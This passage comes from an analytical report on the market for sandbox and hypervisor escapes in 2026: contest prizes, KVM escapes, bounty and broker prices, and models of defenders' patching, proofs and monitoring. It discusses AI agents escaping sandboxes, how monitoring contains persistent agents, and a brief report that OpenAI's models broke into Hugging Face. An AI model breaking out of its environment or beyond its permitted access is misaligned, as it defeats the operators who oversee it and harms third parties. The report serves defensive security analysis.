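| Firecracker | less than in 2026 | $100,000 | none |
| VMware Workstation | $80,000 | not a target | – |
| Oracle VirtualBox | $40,000 | not a target | – |

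To earn the add-on, a contestant had to escape one virtual machine and then run code in another that the same hypervisor managed. The Firecracker prize rose because AWS co-sponsored the event.

The 2025 contest produced the first ESXi exploits in Pwn2Own's history. Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs used a single flaw and won the full $150,000 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). The next day, Corentin Bayet of Reverse Tactics exploited ESXi with two flaws, but one overlapped with an earlier entry, so he received $112,500 (Paganini, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). Other teams escaped from VirtualBox and VMware Workstation, and STAR Labs also broke Docker Desktop, a container product (STAR Labs, 2025). SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) lists $150,000 as the largest single reward, so nobody won the larger Hyper-V prize.

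A year later, two contestants attacked ESXi, both aiming for the add-on. Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team could not get an exploit working in the time allowed (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Nguyen Hoang Thach succeeded again and won $200,000. According to Trend Micro, the escape reached the hypervisor and then changed a different guest on the same host, which is what a cloud provider fears most. The same specialist succeeded in both years, which suggests that the skill is still scarce, but two attempts are too few to show it.

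**Nobody attempted Hyper-V, KVM or Firecracker in 2026.** The schedule Childs published before the contest lists 49 attempts, and only the two on ESXi target a hypervisor. Childs's results for the first two days include no hypervisor attempts. Contestants withdrew five entries, none for a hypervisor.

We can infer very little from the lack of KVM attempts at Pwn2Own. Someone with a suitable exploit had a good reason to take it to Google, whose kvmCTF program offered up to $250,000 for a KVM escape. Pwn2Own offered $50,000, or $100,000 with the add-on.

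Nobody attempted any of the three targets in the contest's container category, which included Firecracker, probably because contestants preferred other targets. If the unclaimed rewards were a sign of difficulty, containers would have become harder to escape since STAR Labs broke Docker Desktop in 2025. That is hard to believe, because models became able to exploit the Linux kernel during that period.

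Some of those targets were also isolation boundaries. Three contestants attacked NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, where winning required running code on the host from inside a container. One received $50,000, another failed, and a third succeeded in a later round for $25,000. Orange Tsai of DEVCORE combined four flaws to escape Microsoft Edge's sandbox and won $175,000. A container escape earned much less than a browser or hypervisor escape, as the ladder of boundaries would suggest, but the organisers set the prizes before seeing any exploits.

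### More entries than places

The contest filled up for the first time. Childs had said registration would close at 5 p.m. on 7 May, but the organisers had to stop accepting entries sooner. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) explains that staff check the research for each entry, set up the exact hardware and watch the attack happen. One researcher tried for three weeks to register and did not get a place.

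Dustin Childs, the Zero Day Initiative's head of threat awareness, attributed the overflow to AI. In Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Childs confirmed that submissions had risen 450% in a year and said researchers were using AI both to find flaws and to write the documents they needed to register. Close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours. The 450% figure appears to cover all submissions to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws all year, not only contest entries.

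A submission does not always contain a working exploit. The initiative now uses AI agents to filter out poor reports, so an analyst looks at "20 cases instead of 1,000", in Childs's words. If that ratio is typical, most of the increase in submissions has little value. But Childs said advanced researchers were still finding flaws that AI reviews had missed.

Trend Micro's staff spoke to teams during the event and found that most used AI agents to choose targets, find flaws and develop exploits. A few worked entirely without AI. In its other account, the company went slightly further and said that every team used language models. It did not say in either account whether the ESXi winner did.

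**Most of the surge was not aimed at hypervisors.** Of the 49 scheduled attempts, 27 were on AI software or NVIDIA products, and Childs said the organisers had expected the AI targets to attract many entries. The rejected entries that Security Point Break describes had similar targets, namely Firefox, NVIDIA software, programs for running AI models and Linux infrastructure. One group reportedly had 86 flaws ready in products that included Docker. By one unverified count, the rejected entries came from more than 150 researchers. No public list covers all of these entries, so some may have involved a hypervisor.

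Duplicates, meaning flaws that somebody already knew about, give a rough idea of which flaws many people could find. Of the 36 attacks that worked on stage, ten used at least one duplicate. Nine of those targeted AI or NVIDIA products, and the other targeted Red Hat Linux. None of the successful escapes from ESXi, Edge or the Container Toolkit involved a duplicate. This fits the view that AI has made easy flaws common knowledge while good escapes remain rare, but one successful hypervisor escape is too small a sample to show much about hypervisors.

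Rejecting entrants also affected the contest's results. A researcher called ggwhyp, whose Firefox attack the organisers had rejected, reported the flaws to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed them, and Childs said the fix broke other Firefox entries. Contestants withdrew two of the three scheduled Firefox attacks, and the third failed. Anyone who saw only the results might have thought Firefox had become very hard to exploit.

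### Three KVM escapes in one summer

Google opened kvmCTF in June 2024. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) explains that participants book a time slot, log in to a virtual machine on a real server and try to attack the host. They have to use a zero-day in KVM itself. The reward depends on how far they get:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen address in the host's memory | $100,000 |
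| Reading any chosen address | $50,000 |
| Writing only near a particular address | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $20,000 |
| Reading only near a particular address | $10,000 |

Google pays 12.5 times as much for a full escape as for a crash. It set these rates when turning a flaw into a reliable exploit was still work for a few specialists. If agents made that step cheap, Google could offer much less for it, but the top reward was still $250,000 in July 2026.

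Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, published three escapes from KVM in the summer of 2026. The dates below come from The Hacker News (2026) and from Kim's page *Zapscape*.

| Name | Host processors | Flaw present since | Fixed | Published | Reported payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | Arm | – | – | June 2026 | none |
| Januscape | Intel and AMD | August 2010 | 19 June 2026 | July 2026 | $250,000 |
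| Zapscape | AMD, some Intel | July 2020 | 21 July 2026 | August 2026 | none |

Kim entered Januscape in kvmCTF. According to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), Google paid the full $250,000 reward. Other reports, including SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*, say only that $250,000 is the maximum. Kim published a version that crashes the host and kept the complete exploit private.

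None of these accounts states whether Kim used AI, so the three escapes are not evidence that AI made KVM cheaper to break, nor do they show that a person can still break it unaided. Kim had a strong record before 2026, with three rewards of $51,337 to $81,337 from Google's similar programme for the Linux kernel, according to Kim's own list of awards.

The Januscape flaw was about 16 years old when developers fixed it, so it was present in KVM throughout kvmCTF's first two years. Anyone who had found it and built the exploit could have claimed $250,000. An operator therefore could infer little from an unclaimed reward about whether KVM contained a flaw that would allow an escape.

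A record of rewards can miss an escape. Zapscape is a flaw in KVM itself, which is what kvmCTF covers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim sent it to the Linux kernel's security team on 11 July, but does not mention a reward. Google may have paid without anyone reporting it, kvmCTF's server may not have met the conditions the flaw requires, or Kim may have given the escape away.

Kim also won $5,000 at Pwn2Own that May for gaining full control of a Red Hat Linux system. The first prize for that target was $20,000, but Kim had drawn the fourth round. Developers fixed Januscape five weeks after the contest. It is not known whether Kim already had the KVM exploit in May, but keeping it for kvmCTF would have made sense, because Google was offering five times the basic Pwn2Own prize.

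Januscape and Zapscape work only if the attacker has administrator rights inside the guest and the host lets guests run virtual machines of their own. Operators who don't offer that feature can switch it off. Zapscape has a further requirement on Intel processors. Kim's published exploit for Zapscape needs changes before it will work on a real cloud server, but Kim called those changes "not a difficult task". UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks that used Januscape.

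*KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Obenour, 2026) quotes a message saying that two Amazon engineers also reported a flaw in the same part of KVM in March, which they had found by fuzzing. Fuzzing is ordinary automation, and the message describes memory corruption and crashes, not a complete escape. Still, a researcher who hopes to sell a KVM flaw now has to consider that a large cloud company might find it first.

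Asked whether KVM flaws would keep appearing, Kim answered yes and advised operators to prepare for regular updates.

### Lower pay for ordinary browser flaws

Browser bounties changed much more than hypervisor prizes. In early May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reported that Google had revised its rewards and that AI had led to a surge of submissions, many of them poor or not exploitable in practice.

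SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory error in Chrome is now $500, which Google multiplies if attackers can easily reach or exploit the flaw. SecurityWeek had reported baseline rewards of $7,000, $10,000 and $25,000 for such errors under earlier rules. The multipliers make a direct comparison difficult, but researchers pointed out that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former level. Google is also ending bonuses it introduced only a year earlier for exploits that achieve particular kinds of control.

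**A full exploit chain against Chrome still earns up to $250,000.** Paganini (2025) reports in *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward* that a researcher had already collected that amount for a sandbox escape in August 2025, so Google has paid the top rate. On Android, Google raised its highest reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for taking lasting control of a phone's security chip without any action by the user. Google is now prioritizing the kinds of flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

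The simplest reading is that flaws became plentiful but complete attacks did not. The laboratory tests partly support this, since models found many browser flaws but the attacks built from Chrome's published fixes failed.

But a bounty reflects what a report is worth to the company that pays for it, which can fall for reasons other than the cost of finding flaws. Google's own tools can now explain a flaw and suggest a fix, so a long written analysis from an outsider is worth less to Google than before. Staff must also spend time checking each report, so a company that receives thousands of weak ones may lower the reward to discourage them, even if a good report is no cheaper to produce. Google expects its total payments to rise in 2026 from a record $17.1 million in 2025, so it is not simply spending less.

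Redesigning a product can also change the price. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), on Mozilla's Attack & Defense blog, announced that only attacks on Firefox's central, unsandboxed process would count as sandbox escapes. Mozilla planned to give the graphics code its own sandbox during 2026, so a flaw there would no longer be enough for a full escape. The reward for such a flaw goes down because the attacker has more left to do.

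SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions because of the flood of AI-assisted research, and d'Antoine (2026) writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that Apple paused its programme as well. When a bounty closes, researchers who want to be paid have one fewer defender to sell to.

### What brokers pay

Brokers' prices should be a better guide to the cost of an escape, because brokers pay for secret access rather than a fix, but the public figures for hypervisors are old. Security Affairs' *Zerodium $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits* reports that the broker Zerodium raised its offer for an ESXi escape from $80,000 in August 2017 to $200,000 and then $500,000. Zerodium's founder said that government customers needed such exploits.

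These were advertised maximums. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned essay on the exploit market, warns against treating offers as sales and reports that intermediaries take a commission of about 15–17%. The broker's offer may therefore not always have been the better one. If Zerodium had paid half of its $500,000 maximum, for example, the seller would have received $250,000, the same as Pwn2Own's prize for Hyper-V.

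For 2026, AISLE cites prices of up to $9 million for an attack that takes over a smartphone without any action by its owner, and $3 million for Chrome and Safari exploits. It gives no price for a hypervisor exploit. The highest advertised price for any exploit was $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019. AISLE argues from the rise in prices that rare flaws keep their value. Cheaper discovery has not visibly reduced the top prices. However, we can't infer the cost of the work from these prices, because phones have become better protected over the same period and governments may be willing to pay more.

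Criminal forums show asking prices but little proof that sellers have the exploits. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes an exploit for Microsoft's Exchange mail server offered for $200,000 in May 2026, the same amount that Pwn2Own paid for breaking Exchange that month. Uzbekistan's security agency, UZCERT, also reported an ESXi escape for sale in *Unknown VMware ESXi Vulnerability Exploit for Sale*, but could not say whether the seller had one.

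D'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, expects AI to disrupt this market by shortening the time an exploit stays useful. D'Antoine calls a zero-day in heavily searched software a "half-day", since buyers have to assume that someone else's model will soon find the same flaw. For example, an exploit worth $1,000 a day to its owner would be worth $300,000 if the flaw stayed secret for 300 days, but only $30,000 if someone found and fixed the flaw after 30 days.

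In the cost model, this reduces *V*, the value of an escape, while automation reduces *c*/*p*, its cost. A broker might therefore offer less for an ESXi escape because it would have a shorter life, even if it was no cheaper to produce. AISLE's rising prices and d'Antoine's half-days are compatible if buyers pay more for the few exploits they expect to last.

### Which prices fell

Payments for ordinary browser flaws have fallen most clearly. Pwn2Own's average payment per zero-day also fell 28%, from about $38,500 in 2025 ($1,078,750 for 28) to about $27,600 in 2026 ($1,298,250 for 47). Much of that drop probably comes from the choice of targets and the reduced prizes in later rounds, so it is weak evidence that costs fell.

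The top rewards for escapes did not fall. Google kept its maximum for Chrome and KVM, Pwn2Own kept its Hyper-V prize, and the top prizes for ESXi and Firecracker rose. But sponsors set these amounts in advance and may not change them for years, so Google's maximum for KVM would be the same even if the cost of an escape had dropped from $200,000 to $20,000.

More people claiming the same reward would be a better sign of falling cost. By that measure, ESXi shows no change, with two successful escapes in 2025 and one in 2026, when the winner also had to reach a second guest. KVM may have changed, since three escapes became public within about two months, but one person was responsible for all three and may or may not have used AI. Hyper-V and Firecracker had no contestants in Berlin, so the contest doesn't show what escaping them costs. PwnEscape did, however, demonstrate an escape from Firecracker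 through the host's kernel.

The cost to an attacker of a hypervisor escape in late 2026 is therefore still unknown. The few published costs come from tests of agents, and there is no current public broker price to compare them with. The organisers of Pwn2Own and kvmCTF could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many entries they receive for each hypervisor, how many they turn away, and how much of the contestants' work was done by AI.

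## What defenders gain from the same automation

The cost of escaping a sandbox or hypervisor depends partly on how many exploitable flaws it still has. Developers can run the same agents as attackers and fix those flaws first, so a cheap way to find flaws could make some sandboxes and hypervisors more expensive to break.

Carlini and colleagues think language models will eventually become a standard tool for defenders, as fuzzers did. They expect a difficult transition first, during which attackers may have the advantage. When developers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would gain the most, and attackers did find flaws faster.

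Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a program has a finite number of flaws and that developers can "finally find them all". Browser makers had never expected to eliminate exploits, so they tried to make them too expensive for all but the richest attackers. An attacker could still spend months of expert work looking for one flaw that the developers' automated tools would miss. Mozilla found no kind of flaw that experts can find and Mythos Preview cannot, so developers can now do the same search cheaply.

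That conclusion assumes that developers can use up a program's flaws. Researchers were arguing about this long before language models.

### Can developers use up a program's flaws?

Publishing a program's source code makes its flaws easier to find, for attackers and defenders alike. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson used a standard model of software testing to work out which side gains more. In this model, developers test a large program for a long time and fix every flaw they find. After *t* tests, the chance that another test finds a flaw is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the original quality of the code.

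Suppose a new tool makes each test as good as ten ordinary ones. If defenders have always used it, they have done the equivalent of 10*t* ordinary tests, so one more ordinary test has only a *K*/(10*t*) chance of finding a flaw. But if an attacker has the same tool, each of their tests counts as ten ordinary ones, which brings the chance back to *K*/*t*. Similarly, Anderson (2005) writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that opening a system lets attackers find flaws sooner, "but it helps the defenders exactly as much".

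The two effects cancel only if the defenders have used the tool from the start. If it is new to both sides, the attacker's chance per test rises to 10*K*/*t*. To bring it back down to *K*/*t*, the defenders must run nine-tenths as many tests with the tool as they had ever run on the program without it. Agents can do that much testing quickly, but people still have to fix the bugs the agents find.

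Anderson also described a case that favours the attacker. A program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find any one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of having removed the attacker's flaw is only 0.1%.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs that software was running out of flaws. Rescorla counted the flaws found in each quarter after release for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None of the four showed a clear decline. Grouping the flaws by the year they entered the software showed a clear decline only for the 1999 group. The data were too noisy to prove that the rate was constant, but they gave little reason to think that years of searching had made the software safer.

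Ozment and Schechter answered with better records in *Milk or Wine*. They studied OpenBSD, whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced 140 flaws to the versions that introduced them. Of the flaws already present when the study period began, people reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The decline was slow. Half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported, and a statistical model suggested that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws after seven and a half years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had used less data and predicted an earlier and faster decline.

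*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but their current developers did not necessarily write safer code.

Reports can also decline because people lose interest, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure how hard anyone was looking. Even a real decline would show only that flaws were getting harder to find with the tools of the time. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 dated from about 1998, so it was in the code for most of the period they studied. By 2005, developers had probably found many of the flaws that people could find then, and a better tool later let both attackers and defenders find more.

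### How many flaws defenders have to fix

A simple model shows how thorough the defenders need to be. Suppose they have fixed a fraction *f* of a program's usable flaws. An attacker finds *k* flaws at random from the original stock, without knowing which ones the defenders have fixed. The chance that the defenders have fixed all of them is *f*^*k*, so the chance that at least one still works is

1 − *f*^*k*

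| Share of flaws fixed | Attacker finds 1 | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.6% (the OpenBSD estimate) | 32% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Fixing 90% of the flaws does little to stop an attacker who can find ten. If agents let the attacker find 100, defenders have to cut the number of unfixed flaws to a tenth to keep the risk the same, and a flaw counts as fixed only once operators have installed the fix.

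The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. **If their tools find the same flaws first, the side that searches further wins.** Suppose a program has 100 flaws and every search finds them in the same order. Defenders who have fixed the first 90 are safe from an attacker who finds only the first ten, whereas under the independent model that attacker has a 65% chance of finding an unfixed flaw. An attacker who reaches the 91st flaw is certain to succeed. Rescorla assumed a random order and acknowledged that a fixed order would make finding and fixing flaws more worthwhile.

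Attackers and defenders who use AI probably find some but not all of the same flaws. Researchers working with AI have repeatedly found flaws that someone else had just reported, which suggests a good deal of overlap. But Google runs its models over Chrome's code several times because they find different flaws on each run. Anderson noted that a program may seem reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then show several new bugs as soon as a second person tests it. An attacker therefore has a good reason to use a different model from the defenders, or to direct the same one differently.

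New code adds flaws that defenders have not had time to find. If they have fixed 99 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds ten at random has a 10% chance of finding the unfixed one. If new code adds nine more, the chance of finding an unfixed flaw rises to more than 60%. In OpenBSD, later versions introduced 53 of the 140 flaws that Ozment and Schechter counted. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could make this worse if programs become too complicated for people to understand, because flaws might then multiply faster than tools can find them.

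Layers help defenders. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a working flaw in each of two independent layers and needs both, the chance of an escape is 1%.

### What browser makers have fixed

Chrome and Firefox provide the clearest evidence of what developers can do with these tools.

| Software and period | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| Firefox, typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| Firefox, February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month |
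| Firefox, April 2026 | 423 |
| Chrome, versions 149 and 150 | 1,072 |
| Chrome, version 153 (September 2026) | 230 |

Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The first release of version 149 fixed 429 of them, a record for a single Chrome update according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities*. Google doesn't say how many of the flaws AI found, but WIRED reports that the Chrome team's own AI tools were largely responsible for the increase.

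One of the bugs AI found was a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who controlled the renderer could use it to read files on the user's computer.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that 423 flaws were fixed in April. These included 271 that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in a single release, 180 of them rated high-severity. People outside Mozilla reported only 41. Some of the AI finds were sandbox escapes, which fuzzers rarely detect. Although finding flaws now took little work, fixing them still took a lot, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

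These counts show how many flaws developers removed but not what fraction remains, and the model depends on that fraction. Browser developers disagree somewhat about how far they have got. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. In July, Chrome's director of engineering, Doug Turner, told WIRED that new discoveries seem to drop off in a mature product once developers have fixed most of what AI can find.

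Chrome's later updates are inconclusive. Version 153 had far fewer fixes than 149 or 150, but Google was moving to more frequent releases, so each version covered less time. Google also released another 108 fixes in a separate update the same month (Google, 2026).

The dates in Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for version 153, show a backlog of fixes. Google itself found more than 100 of the 230 flaws between March and May but did not ship the fixes until September. Nearly all of these were of medium or low severity. Most of the high-severity flaws Google found dated from July and August, so it seems to have fixed the dangerous ones first. Still, an attacker building an exploit chain may need a minor flaw to complete it.

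Developers could estimate *f* from outside reports. If outsiders report 40 flaws and the developers had already fixed 30 of them, *f* is about 75%, provided the two groups searched independently. If both used the same AI model, the estimate would be too high. Google and Mozilla could publish this figure, which would measure their progress better than a count of fixes.

Unlike attackers, developers can search new code before anyone uses it, which reduces the number of flaws it adds. Google's tools check each proposed change to Chrome, and in May they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users, at least one of them critical. The tools also look for changes that make older, harmless code dangerous.

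### The missing figures for hypervisors

Comparable counts for KVM, QEMU, Hyper-V, ESXi and Firecracker do not seem to be public. Microsoft and VMware's owner, Broadcom, may be searching their own code with AI, but outsiders can't tell how many flaws they have found or how many remain.

Developers of QEMU and KVM had probably not yet removed most of the flaws that the model tested by Trail of Bits could find. The best evidence is the last round of that test, in which the agent, working as an attacker, found six unfixed flaws: three in QEMU, two in its networking library and one in KVM. A single run would have been unlikely to find so many if developers had already removed most of them. Developers had fixed two of the six by the time Trail of Bits published its account.

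The three KVM escapes that Kim published in the summer support the same conclusion, since one of the flaws had survived for 16 years. Anthropic's search of Firecracker has produced one publicly known flaw. Firecracker may have few flaws, or most of the findings may still be secret.

Browser makers also employ large teams to fix flaws and can send updates directly to users, advantages that many open-source projects lack. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in November. But Chrome relies on such projects too. It has more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form, and its developers may have to wait for someone else to fix a flaw in one of them.

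So far, the evidence that automation favours defenders is much stronger for browsers than for hypervisors. For most hypervisors, no one has publicly shown that defenders are ahead of attackers who use the same model.

### Giving attackers less to reach

Fixing a flaw removes one way in, but an operator who removes an unnecessary device removes every flaw in its code, including those nobody has found. This protection does not depend on who has the better model or how long an attacker keeps trying.

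In the Trail of Bits test, leaving out the display made one QEMU flaw useless. Operators who do not let guests run their own virtual machines are safe from two of Kim's KVM escapes. Firecracker leaves out many more features, and it was the only target in the Trail of Bits test that the agent could not escape.

Firecracker has about one-twentieth as much code as KVM with QEMU, but it may not have one-twentieth as many flaws. Across eight versions of OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between how much code a version added or changed and how many flaws it introduced. Eight versions are too few to rule out a link. But the rate varied widely, from no reported flaws in one version to 33 per million lines in another, so what the code does matters a great deal. Code that processes complicated input from a hostile guest is probably riskier than the same amount of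 code that starts the monitor.

Designers can also remove a whole method of attack without removing any features. In recent years, researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects in its central process. Mozilla changed the design so that such objects cannot be altered by default, which meant it no longer had to find and fix each instance of the problem. When its developers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many attempts to use the same method, which the new design had blocked. This is some of the best public evidence that a hard barrier can stop an agent.

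### Memory-safe code and its limits

Most of the severe flaws in isolation software are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these. In Google's release notes for Chrome 153, all five critical flaws and about three-quarters of the high-severity ones were memory errors. Most of the medium-severity flaws were mistakes a programmer can make in any language, such as a missing permission check, a misleading message or a leak of private information.

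Even a memory-safe virtual machine monitor must contain some code that the language doesn't protect, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in such code. The unprotected parts are easy to identify, so developers can concentrate their searches on them, though attackers can too.

Old code is a bigger obstacle. Mozilla helped to develop Rust but says it cannot stop everything else to rewrite decades of Firefox code in it. Google is rewriting only selected parts of Chrome, such as those that process images and fonts, where flaws have been common. Elsewhere, it is making the existing C++ code safer:

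- Its developers have adapted 97% of Chrome's own code to meet strict rules against reading or writing past the end of a block of memory.
- They are adding a protection to the main part of the graphics process that should neutralise up to 90% of use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. It makes the browser somewhat slower.

Google expects such measures to bring diminishing returns within a few years, after which it will have to rely more on Rust. It also thinks AI could speed up rewriting projects that would once have taken years or never happened. If so, automation would help defenders permanently remove a whole class of flaws from each rewritten component, as well as find flaws faster. But the rewritten code can contain new mistakes of other kinds.

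### Formal proof

A formal proof establishes that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, and a computer can check each step of the proof. A search that finds no flaws is weaker evidence, because a better tool might still find one. In the cost model, a proof makes *p* zero for attacks that rely on that kind of flaw, however much the attacker spends.

Formal verification has been expensive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) notes that proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Few companies would pay for that much work, especially if they had to revise the proof every time they changed the code.

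Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs that made the property false before it could complete the proof. These proofs are much narrower than seL4's, which covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable. One proof rules out crashes from memory errors in test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors, but only for programs that do one thing at a time and for input below a fixed size.

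Researchers have also proved properties of hypervisors. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of KVM divided into a small core that controls access to guests' memory and a much larger part that does everything else. The paper proves that the core protects each guest's data even if an attacker takes over the rest. AWS has since announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of its own hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. AWS has proved mathematically that the engine isolates them.

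Both designs make proof practical by keeping the proved part small. This suits isolation, because a guest's safety can depend on a few simple rules about what may access which memory. But most of the software remains unproved, so an attacker might still crash the host, or take over a simulated device and use it to attack something else the device can reach.

A proof depends on assumptions even for the code it covers. It may assume that the processor works as documented, which leaves out attacks that infer secrets from timing. It may cover the source code but not the program that the compiler produces from it. The property being proved can also be wrong or incomplete. If the designers forget to require that a guest cannot write to a certain area of memory, a correct proof will not reveal the mistake. An attacker facing a proved component will probably look for an assumption that is false on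 a particular machine, which may take less work than searching for flaws in the code.

AI could shift the balance towards defenders most in proving software correct, because writing a proof takes great patience and a computer can check the result. Checking the proof's assumptions still takes human judgement. The published work does not include a low-cost AI-written proof for a complete virtual machine monitor, so it is too early to say how much the cost of proofs has fallen for isolation software.

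### Monitoring and short-lived environments

When prevention fails, operators can still stop an attack in progress. Trail of Bits recommends reducing the attack surface, giving agents as few permissions as possible, keeping logs and actively monitoring what the agents do.

The earlier formula for crashes, *p*/(*p* + *q*), shows why monitoring can be effective. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*) and a 1% chance of ending the whole attack with a crash (*q*). The attacker will eventually escape half the time. If monitoring raises *q* to 19%, the chance of escape falls to 5%, even though the boundary is no harder to break. Monitoring therefore turns persistence, one of an agent's main strengths, into a weakness, because each extra attempt is another chance to get caught.

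This helps much less against an attacker who has practised on a copy and needs only one attempt. Monitoring then has to detect the escape or what the attacker does next. If the attacker moves as fast as the agents in the PaperCut campaign, no human team can respond in time. Software would have to cut off the connection automatically, so operators would have to accept some interruptions from false alarms.

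Short-lived environments and time limits have the same weakness. They can interrupt a slow search for an exploit, but they do little against a finished one such as Calif's, which took about 30 seconds. The operator has to rely on the boundary itself to stop an attacker who already has a working exploit.

Monitoring works best on agents that a company runs in its own sandbox. The company chooses their tasks and can record every command, so it can recognise unusual behaviour more easily than a cloud provider that hosts strangers' programs. It also decides whether the agents can practise on a copy of the sandbox. But companies do not always use this control well. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

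**Public tests have rarely included active defenders.** Nobody monitored the containers in SandboxEscapeBench or the host that Trail of Bits used, and AISI's simulated company network had no security team. The main exception is DARPA's 2016 contest, in which the machines also defended their own programs, though none of those was a hypervisor. The success rates from recent tests therefore describe attacks on unmonitored systems. A tester could measure how much monitoring helps by running the same agent against the same hypervisor with and without a security team and comparing how often it escapes.
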